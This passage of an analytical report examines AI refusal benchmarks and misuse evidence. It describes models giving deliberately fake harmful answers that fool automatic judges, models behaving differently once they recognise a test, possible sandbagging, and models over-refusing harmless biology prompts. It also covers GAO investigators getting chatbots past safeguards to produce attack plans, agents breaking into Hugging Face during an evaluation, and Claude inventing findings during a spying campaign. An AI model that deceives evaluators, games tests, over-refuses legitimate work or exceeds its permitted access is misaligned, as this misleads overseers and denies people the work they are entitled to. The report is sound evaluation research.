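These changes also show that a provider can improve its refusal rate on either hazardous or harmless prompts without making the other much worse, although stricter services in *BioSecBench-Refusal* currently tend to refuse more legitimate work. Opus 5.5 became much more useful to biologists while refusing almost as many hazardous prompts as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused many more hazardous prompts with little loss on harmless ones.

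A comparison between models is therefore reliable only if the evaluators tested them at about the same time. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than 20 points in May and lost to it by more than 20 points in July. A regulator who relied on the May results would have ranked the two models in the wrong order within weeks.

### Answers that only look harmful

A refusal test counts every substantive reply as help, although some contain very little. In *RefusalBench*, 15.8% of replies attempted the task but left out important parts, and half of the 18 frontier models often did this on dual-use prompts. Other replies look complete but are deliberately wrong.

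*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models on clearly harmful requests, giving them a choice to refuse, comply, or write a fake answer that sounded harmful but would not work. Many models tended to choose the fake answer. Newer and larger models in Google's Gemini family chose it more often, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The study found no clear cause, and neither extra reasoning nor the training methods it compared made a significant difference.

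The researchers then told the models to write convincing fakes, and ran the replies through eight automatic judges that are popular in tests of attacks on safeguards. All eight misclassified fakes as genuinely harmful answers, and more capable models generally produced better fakes. Two of the judges failed even though they were designed to distinguish accurate harmful answers from ones that merely comply.

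Fakes can reverse the order of two models. The figures below are invented and show what happens to 100 harmful requests.

| | Refused | Fake answer | Real help | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% |
| Model B | 85 | 0 | 15 | 85% |

Model B refuses more often than model A, but it gives real help to 15 people, while model A gives real help to 10. An automatic judge that counts the fake answers as harmful would record 30 harmful answers from model A, three times the true number.

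It is unclear how often models give fake answers in ordinary use. The researchers offered the fake answer as an option and gave examples of it, so their results show how models respond when someone suggests it. They do cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of similar replies during attempts to get past safeguards. If such replies are common, refusal rates understate how well some models withhold dangerous information.

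Fake answers would still make a poor safeguard. A model that misjudged a legitimate chemist's request could give false laboratory instructions without warning, which is worse for the chemist than a refusal. Developers can look for fakes with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers tested their probes on mathematics questions with known answers, and in larger models the probes reliably separated deliberate errors from correct answers. Outside testers who have only the public interface can't use this method because they can't see the model's internal activity.

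### Graders that make mistakes

Deciding whether a reply is a refusal is much easier than deciding whether dangerous instructions would work. *RefusalBench* used three AI judges for its main prompts, and all three disagreed with one another on only 2% of the replies. In 256 of those 257 cases, they disagreed mostly about the kind of refusal.

The researchers also checked the simple phrase scan they used on the control set. It agreed with the judges on 97.3% of a sample of 150 prompts. The scan missed four hedged refusals but never counted an answer as a refusal, so apologies followed by full answers caused no errors in this sample, though they had seemed likely to.

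However, graders can agree because they share a mistake, as the eight judges did with the fakes, so comparison with human graders is better evidence that they are right. In *BioTIER*, the AI graders agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly 96% of the time.

A 4% grading error rate matters most for the strictest models. Suppose a grader misjudges 4% of refusals and 4% of answers. A model that actually refuses 98% of harmful requests would score about 94%, and two-thirds of the harmful answers recorded for it would be misgraded refusals. A model that actually refuses half of the requests would still score 50%, because the mistakes would cancel out. The strictest models' scores are also the closest together, with only 0.9 points separating the top two on *BioTIER*. System-level blocks reduce the problem, since many of them need no grader.

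Experts could not grade every reply. Testing 52 models ten times on 542 prompts produces 281,840 replies, which would take about 9,400 hours to grade at two minutes each. Checking a random 1,000 of them would take about 33 hours and would measure an error rate of 4% to within about 1.2 points. That is quick enough to do routinely, at least for judging whether a reply is a refusal. Experts are less reliable at judging how dangerous a reply is, as the chemists' widely different ratings of Mythos 5.1 suggest.

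### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators who rely on refusal tests also assume that a model treats them like any other user. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that many alignment tests were tests. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the model's system card, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, the model "would generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Anthropic expected refusals prompted by suspicion of a test to be rare in ordinary use.

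Models have recognised tests more often since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped something the model did in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

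It is not obvious whether a model will be more cautious in tests or in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what Anthropic saw in Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI suggests that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose help explain the gap. For example, a model might try to get around an obstacle if it thinks the obstacle is part of a puzzle, but might stop if it suspects the test is measuring its caution.

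Suppose a model suspects it is being tested 43% of the time during an evaluation and never in real use. If it refuses 95% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 85% when it doesn't, its measured refusal rate would be about 89%, four points above its rate in real use. If it instead refused 75% when it suspected a test, the measured rate would be about 81%, four points too low. An evaluator could not tell from the measured rate alone whether it was too high or too low.

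Test recognition probably matters less for the biology benchmarks than for alignment tests. Most of the refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal* came from provider filters, and there is no obvious reason why a filter that reacts to the text would treat an evaluator differently. Test recognition matters more for a model's own refusals and for capability tests. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's August risk report considers the possibility that a model could deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks, either by choice or on someone's instructions. Such a model would look less dangerous than it is.

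Evaluations can still be useful for comparing models that recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that scored better in its evaluation also tended to behave better in real use. An evaluation can therefore misestimate how often models misbehave and still rank them correctly.

### Anthropic's recommendations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. This includes whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. Under that definition, refusing is only one of the things a model might do well or badly.

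Several of the recommendations, as Ryan reports them, address the faults above:

- Measure both how readily a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.
- Test whole conversations, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually.
- Check automatic graders against human experts.
- Report statistical uncertainty, and record the test's settings so that others can repeat it.
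- Have measurement specialists and experts in the subject design the test together.

Most of this advice would repair refusal tests without changing their basic form. *BioTIER*, *RefusalBench* and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index already report both kinds of error. Measuring refusals of harmless questions also shows when safeguards are distorting a capability test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when its refusals counted as wrong answers. Full records of the settings might also explain why Kimi K2.6's results differ so much between two benchmarks.

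*BioTIER* and *RefusalBench* both send a single message and score the reply, which is easy to repeat exactly. In a conversation, the next message depends on the model's last answer, so two models soon face different questions, and the outcome depends partly on how skilled and persistent the questioner is. A refusal test that uses whole conversations is therefore close to an adversarial test of safeguards. It is more realistic, but its results are harder to compare across models.

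If models follow Anthropic's advice on sensitive subjects, evaluators will need a measure other than the refusal rate for many requests. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic advises that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal", and that a model should help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that could enable harm. Counting refusals cannot score such a reply. Someone has to judge whether the model left out the details that mattered, which takes much the same expertise as telling real instructions from a convincing fake. The automatic judges in the 2025 study failed to tell those apart, so the better measure depends on the less reliable kind of grading, and expert checks become much more important.

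Counting refusals still makes sense when no part of a request should be answered, as in *RefusalBench*'s control set. Seven of the 19 models refused every prompt in that set in every run, so it can't rank the strictest models against each other. It can still identify weak models, such as the three that refused only 1.3% of the time, and faults in new versions of strong ones.

Anthropic doesn't yet follow its own advice closely in its products. The four Claude models in *RefusalBench* refused every dual-use prompt, almost always with what look like stock replies, and in early November Opus 5.5 refused about 43% of *BioTIER*'s harmless prompts. The advice is more credible in one respect because Claude models score very well on refusing hazardous prompts and unusually badly on harmless ones. A company that wanted to make its products look good would have recommended reporting only the results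 on hazardous prompts.

The advice is harder to apply when tests must be realistic. A model is less likely to recognise a test that gives it real tools and a live internet connection, but such a test can cause harm outside the laboratory. Ryan reports that after its own incidents Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access, and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need it. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, so outsiders have limited means of checking whether developers follow the advice.

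Even a test that followed every recommendation would not fully show whether a response makes harm more likely, which is what Anthropic's definition requires. An expert reading the conversation can judge whether an answer is accurate and dangerous, but can't observe whether the user would have found the information elsewhere or been able to use it.

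## Do refusals stop people who mean harm?

Most refusal tests end when the model refuses, but a person who means harm may reword the request, come back the next day or open another service. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, tried this covertly in spring 2026 with the four most-used chatbots in the United States: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first but later gave information that GAO judged useful for planning an attack. GAO published the findings on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

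### Four covert tests

With the help of experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and identified them by letter in the results, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

The blogger Brinsa (2026) describes the procedure in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts prepared from government and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, writing each message in response to the chatbot's last answer. They had planned to stop when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every chatbot produced such information in less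 than 12 working hours.

The prepared prompts amounted to a small refusal test, and all four chatbots passed it. A regulator who saw only those results would have expected the investigators to fail.

GAO checked the chatbots' information by doing its own research, visiting suggested locations and interviewing experts, including a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of technology and cybersecurity audits, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the commander confirmed the explosive device would work. The investigators built nothing and left some steps unchecked because of safety and time constraints.

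GAO called the plans "largely viable", meaning a person could probably carry out a plan based on the information. It did not claim an attack would succeed, which would also depend on circumstances such as the weather and the police. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists some of the errors: a proposed date that matched no scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers the chatbot overlooked. Walsh says the answers about explosives contained no invented information.

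GAO's experts judged whether the content was right, which is a stricter check than most benchmarks use. Deliberate fakes are therefore unlikely to explain the results, at least for the explosives.

The tests are therefore good evidence that persistent investigators could get past the safeguards on these four services quickly. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues treats safeguards as a delay, and on that view 12 hours would hardly matter to an attacker prepared to spend weeks. The safeguards added less than 12 hours, because that figure includes the time the investigators would have needed without them.

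It is much less clear how often other people would succeed, because GAO tested each chatbot only once. All four tests succeeded, but a team with a 47% chance of success on each test would still succeed in all four about one time in 20. One success against a chatbot shows that its safeguards can be bypassed, but it is weak evidence of how likely that is.

The investigators made the plans by combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. They posed as novices, but a real novice might not have known which answers to pursue or which gaps to fill. The viability of the plans therefore depended partly on the investigators' skill.

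GAO also did not compare the chatbots with a search engine. In its summary, GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, "rather than weeks or months". When Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over searching, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring a gain in speed was outside its scope. The "weeks or months" estimate is therefore a judgement. GAO's tests bear on b, the chance of getting help despite the safeguards, but not on how much the help adds. Measuring that takes a controlled comparison with ordinary search.

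### The companies' replies

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and each company has since released newer models. But a service can also become less strict over time. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on *BioTIER* fell by about 15 points between May and July 2026, so each claim of improvement needs its own evidence.

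OpenAI reran the requests from GAO's test on GPT-6 Astra. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Astra refused the prompts that had produced the three ChatGPT responses OpenAI thought fell short of its policies. Astra also refused more often overall and offered safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

A replay is easier to pass than the original test. GAO's investigators wrote each message in reply to the older ChatGPT's last response. If Astra had refused a message, they would have written a different one, but a replay sends the same recorded messages however Astra responds. A fair retest would give new investigators the same 24 hours with Astra.

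OpenAI also asked GAO to make clear which details came from ChatGPT and which from the investigators or other sources. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had in the end provided information someone could use in an attack. Both can be right, since ChatGPT may have supplied something useful without supplying most of the plan.

Anthropic, which raised the most objections to the method, said that GAO had not measured uplift because it had no baseline without a model, and that the chatbots could not be meaningfully compared because they had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed that its tests covered only one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between the products. Anthropic also asked for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according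 to government report*. GAO withheld its prompts from the public report so that nobody could copy them, which is sensible but prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests.

These objections don't affect GAO's central finding, which doesn't depend on a baseline or a ranking. Anthropic's broader defence was that it uses several layers of safeguards because it expects any single one to fail. Some of the companies' other layers did act, but late. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had finished. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO could not tell whether safeguards or faults were responsible. Removing a conversation the next day does little to stop someone who has already copied the answers. Suspending an account that late is useful mainly if the company also alerts someone who can intervene, since carrying out an attack takes longer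 than planning it.

Google said it expects users to follow its policy against using Gemini for dangerous activities. The policy gives Google grounds to ban an account, but it will not deter someone already planning a serious crime.

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates different users differently, and that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. Paying leaves a record that could help the police and might deter some people. But if a subscription brings lighter moderation, an attacker who doesn't expect to escape can get it for the price of one month. SpaceXAI's reply also means that a refusal rate measured on one type of account may not apply to another.

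Tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in summer 2025 had given some warning of GAO's result. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that in simulated misuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with requests to plan terrorist attacks with little resistance, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better. Both companies cautioned that these were artificial stress tests. The models were also older than the ones GAO used. Still, the results suggest that testers who press a model through simulated misuse can find the kind of weakness that GAO missed with its prepared prompts.

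### Three responses out of 325

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO and found that three fell short of its current policies. Although more than 99% of the individual responses were acceptable to OpenAI, ChatGPT failed the test as a whole because the investigators still got what they were after.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. If each attempt has a chance f of producing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is

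1 − (1 − f)^n

At a 1% failure rate, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

If a developer cuts a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that someone gets past its refusals at least once in 100 independent tries falls from 63% to about 10%. Trying 1,000 times brings the chance back to 63%. That would be tedious by hand, but a script can do it easily unless the developer limits or bans the account.

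Real attempts are not independent, though, and this can raise or lower the chance of success. A filter that blocks a sentence once will usually block it again, so trying it 100 times may be little better than trying it once. Failures also tend to cluster by subject. Suppose a model always answers questions on one topic in 100 and never answers on the other 99. Its average failure rate is 1%, but a person who cares about a single topic has a 1% chance of success however often they ask. If half of all topics instead had a 2% failure rate and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of success over 100 attempts would be about 43%. *BioTIER* found this kind of clustering, with most models answering every prompt on one catastrophic theme.

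Attackers' chances improve as they learn. GAO's prepared prompts failed on every chatbot and its improvised ones eventually worked, so the chance of success presumably rose as the investigators saw how each chatbot reacted. A ban lowers the chances by ending the attempts, at least until the person opens another account. The real chance could therefore be higher or lower than 63%. That figure shows only that even if the failure rate per answer looks negligible, a person who keeps trying can have a large chance of success.

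An attacker may also need the model to fail more than once. Suppose a plan requires five separate pieces of information that the model should withhold, and each attempt to get a piece has an independent 1% chance of success. With 100 attempts at each piece, the chance of getting any one of them is about 63%, and the chance of getting all five is about 10%. With 300 attempts at each, the chance of getting all five rises to about 78%. Needing several pieces therefore protects well against casual users but much less well against persistent ones.

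Counting all 325 prompts also understates the failure rate on the requests that mattered. FedScoop reports Walsh as saying that one company sorted more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Based on the total, the company appears to be OpenAI. If so, leaving out the harmless third raises the failure rate from 0.9% to about 1.4%. The relevant denominator might be even smaller, because many prompts in a long conversation only prepare for a later one.

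OpenAI's count also leaves it unclear where the useful information came from. The three responses may have contained everything important, or the investigators may have drawn on some of the other 322, which OpenAI considers acceptable, and on sources outside ChatGPT. In the second case, the investigators could have reached the same result even if ChatGPT had scored perfectly under OpenAI's policy, because the harm came from combining answers that were each permissible. Graders would have to read the whole conversation to detect it.

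The choice of test may soon matter in law. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's work and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, says she will look into requiring more rigorous safety testing. All four chatbots might have passed a rule that set a minimum refusal rate per answer, but they would have failed a rule based on whether a trained tester could reach a harmful goal within a fixed number of hours.

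### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

GAO's investigators only pretended to mean harm, but in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a real spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions.

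A refusal test that used only openly malicious requests would not have predicted this. The operators hid the campaign's purpose from the model, and the individual tasks resembled legitimate security work. Companies pay specialists to probe their networks in much the same way, so a model that refused all such tasks would be useless for that work.

In an experiment by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most openly criminal requests but answered nearly all the routine technical ones. This result came closer to a prediction, because it suggested that a capable attacker would get help by asking routine questions. That is roughly what happened, though the agent carried out the tasks itself instead of just explaining them. The experiment didn't show how well an agent could string such tasks together, which capability tests would need to measure.

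Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings during the campaign, so the operators had to check its work. Attackers who get past refusals still have to deal with such errors, which probably protected some targets in 2025. But the errors are a poor safeguard, because developers are working hard to remove them for their honest customers.

Anthropic discovered the campaign by noticing suspicious activity on its service. It then banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that patterns across an account are much easier to judge than single requests. It also shows the limits of relying on detection alone, since some intrusions succeeded before Anthropic acted.

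Anthropic is the main source for all of this, including the estimate that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The company has some reason to publicise catching a foreign state. It also has a reason to play down how much its product helped, but an estimate that high hardly minimises the product's role.

### Patterns in the threat reports

Developers regularly publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found on their own services. Anthropic's August 2025 report, as The Decoder describes it, includes three cases that refusal tests would have predicted to very different degrees.

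- **Ransomware:** a criminal with little technical skill used Claude to build software that locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to others. A test that asks a model for plainly malicious software measures something close to this, so a poor score would have been a useful warning.
- **Extortion:** a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and demand money. The model helped to choose which data to steal and how much to demand. Single-message tests would miss most of this, but a test that follows an agent through a whole crime might have caught it.
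- **Job fraud:** North Korean workers used Claude to get remote jobs at American technology companies under false pretences. A job application or a programming task looks the same whoever is behind it, so refusal tests have almost nothing to measure.

The job fraud is the hardest of these for a model to prevent, but an employer can stop it by checking identities carefully.

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a pattern that no test of a single model can detect. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the people behind hacking and influence operations typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models to carry out the plans. OpenAI banned several accounts tied to state campaigns. Refused users might switch to a second model, as discussed earlier, but these users divided the work between models, whether or not any model had refused them.

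Responsibility is hard to assign when someone splits an operation between different companies' models. One model might draft a plan for reaching voters in a particular country, and another might write the posts. Each company can test its own model, find that the answers were acceptable and report a low failure rate. Only an investigator who saw both accounts would recognise the operation, and competitors don't normally share their users' conversations.

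Google's threat intelligence group similarly found in January 2025 that state-backed hackers mostly used Gemini to work faster on ordinary tasks, such as researching targets, fixing code and writing text. It did not find that the model had given them new abilities. The finding is nearly two years old and predates the wide use of agents, so it is weak evidence about how skilled attackers work today.

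Two cases from 2026 suggest that attackers have since handed more of the work to AI. Both come from GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a separate assessment that draws on industry reports. In June, investigators found that an attacker had several AI agents working in a laboratory for testing malicious code. The agents searched published research for ways to avoid detection, tried them against security products and reported the results.

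Security companies run very similar laboratories to improve their products, so each of the agents' tasks would look legitimate on its own. A refusal test might still have been informative if the attacker used a commercial model and openly asked it for malicious code. If the attacker ran an open-weight model with its refusals removed, the original model's refusal score would have been irrelevant.

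In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack. The attacker reportedly used credentials stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Better refusals might have slowed the attacker down. Multi-factor authentication would probably have blocked the logins whichever AI service the attacker used, and would also have blocked attackers who used no AI.

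The case therefore supports both sides. The critics are right that an old weakness in the victims' defences made the attack possible. But the attacker had little skill, and refusals should hinder that type of user most. The attacker also relied on services that could have refused. If all of them had detected the purpose and done so, the attack might have been much smaller, though a refusal by only one would probably have achieved less.

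### After a company flags an account

Harm sometimes happens even after a developer recognises the danger. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user's account over violent content, and the company banned it. Staff considered contacting the Canadian police, but OpenAI decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police afterwards.

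Public criticism centred on OpenAI's decision not to contact the police earlier. Refusal rates don't measure how a company handles that decision, and OpenAI would have faced it even if the model had refused every violent request from the account. OpenAI did find and remove the account, but banning someone from a service doesn't change what they intend to do.

A lower threshold for referring accounts to the police would also mean more reports about harmless people. As an invented example, suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, the police receive 2,000 reports for every attacker, many of them about novelists, distressed teenagers and people with a dark sense of humour. If it reports only the 200 most alarming accounts, and these include two of the five, the police receive 100 reports for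 every attacker, but three attackers go unreported. Nobody has published good estimates of the real numbers. Refusals involve a similar trade-off, because a model that refuses more harmful requests tends to refuse more harmless ones too, but a mistaken report can send the police to an innocent person's home.

Outsiders could test this stage too. An evaluator could give a company's reviewers invented accounts, some ordinary and some written by specialists in violent threats, and record which ones the reviewers refer and how long they take. GAO did something like this by accident with its covert accounts. The companies' delayed reactions to those accounts may matter as much as the failed refusals, since Hassan has also called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement.

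In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* recalls the intrusion among other incidents. There was no malicious user to refuse or report. Refusal tests score a model's response to a user's harmful request, so they could not have measured the danger that agents would attack an outside company while pursuing a task their developer had set.

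### The people who gave up

These cases make refusals look ineffective, but that is partly because of which cases get reported. Threat reports describe people who got some help before the company caught them. They leave out people who asked once, were refused and gave up, because those people did nothing worth reporting.

Two invented situations show how little the published cases can settle.

| | Refusals deter most people | Refusals deter nobody |
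|---|---|---|
| People who ask for harmful help | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who give up after a refusal | 950 | 0 |
| People who get help | 50 | 50 |
| People whom the company catches and reports | 10 | 10 |

Both situations produce a report of ten cases in which refusals failed, even though in the left-hand column refusals stopped 95% of the people who meant harm. A reader who has only the ten cases can't tell which column is closer to the truth.

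The record also leaves out successful attackers. Skilled users who avoid detection never appear in threat reports, and neither do people who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can monitor them. Companies also choose which cases to publish. The missing cases therefore include the best evidence that refusals stop people, along with some of the best evidence that they fail.

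GAO avoided part of this problem by following every test from start to finish, but its investigators were unusual because they had instructions to continue and no reason to fear arrest. An angry person who asks on impulse might stop at the first refusal, especially if they realise the company may be keeping a record. A determined group might continue for months, far beyond GAO's 24-hour limit. About three-quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's competition never got past any model's safeguards, which suggests that persistence is not enough for everyone, though they faced newer models and had little to lose by giving up.

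There is little direct evidence that refusals deter attackers. In the same January 2025 report, Google described an attacker who asked Gemini for code to flood a website with traffic and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. The case shows that a refusal can end a conversation, but not that the attacker gave up, since they might have got the code from another model or an ordinary search minutes later.

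Developers hold better data and could publish how many of the users they refuse on a dangerous subject ask again, how many later get an answer, and how many leave. But most of these users are probably harmless, like the biologists whose ordinary questions Claude Opus 5.5 refused. If 2% of refused users meant harm, a random sample of 400 would contain about eight of them, too few to support any firm conclusion. A developer could instead start with accounts that its investigators had already judged malicious, but that sample would leave out the malicious users it hadn't caught.

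## Does access to a model make people more able to cause harm?

Unlike uplift trials, GAO's covert tests did not compare using a model with using ordinary search. So far, uplift trials suggest that models help people a great deal with written and computer-based tasks in biology and chemistry. The one large trial in a physical laboratory found no significant gain in the work people finished, but it was too small to rule out a substantial gain.

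### How an uplift trial works

Experimenters first choose whom to test, because a model may help novices and trained biologists by very different amounts. They then randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, so that the two groups differ in talent, motivation and prior knowledge only by chance. Both groups can usually use the internet, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model.

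Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the model does the task alone. If the model scores as well alone as people do with its help, those people may only be copying its answers. That would still be worrying, because an attacker needs little skill to copy an answer.

The experimenters can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can give opposite impressions.

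| Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The formula for extra harm uses the difference, p1 − p0, because that determines how many additional attempts succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, which allows comparisons between tasks scored on different scales. The ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it. They treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

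In a small trial, access to a model could easily appear to make people more able to cause harm when it doesn't. If 3% of people can do a task unaided, there is a 47% chance that nobody in a comparison group of 25 will succeed. A single success in the group with model access would then make the ratio of the two success rates infinite.

### The first trials

The early studies asked people to write plans. In a RAND study published in 2024, small teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023.

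OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher with access to the model and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models and people's experience of using them have changed so much.

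### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by having novices do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to models and 76 to have only the internet. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

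Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three formed a core sequence that modelled part of the work of producing a virus, using materials that couldn't cause disease. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

The group with models could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines.

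| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Kept cells alive and growing | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |

The main result slightly favours the internet group, but only nine people finished. If two more participants with models had finished, the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 0.24 to 2.62. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, the true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

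Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates than they observed. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, and a trial of this size would very probably have detected that gap. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and moderate evidence against a tripling.

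Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

The interval includes both 1, which would mean no effect, and 2, which would mean a doubling. The trial therefore neither proves that models don't help novices nor establishes the 1.4 as a real gain. A regulator could still use the result to rule out larger effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that might concern a safety assessor, and both intervals lie well below that. A regulator worried about a doubling could not rule one out from this trial.

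People's progress through the tasks shows better signs of a benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The model group also succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out, which partly undoes the random assignment, and it is one of several the researchers made.

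### Similar models, tested on a computer

Models helped novices much more with answering questions than with handling cells. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. After statistical adjustment, novices got about 5% of the problems right with the internet and more than 17% with models.

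That is a difference of about 12 points and a ratio of roughly 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is always larger than the ratio of success rates when both exceed 1. Its 95% interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. But the experts were limited to 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a model could replace an expert in a laboratory.

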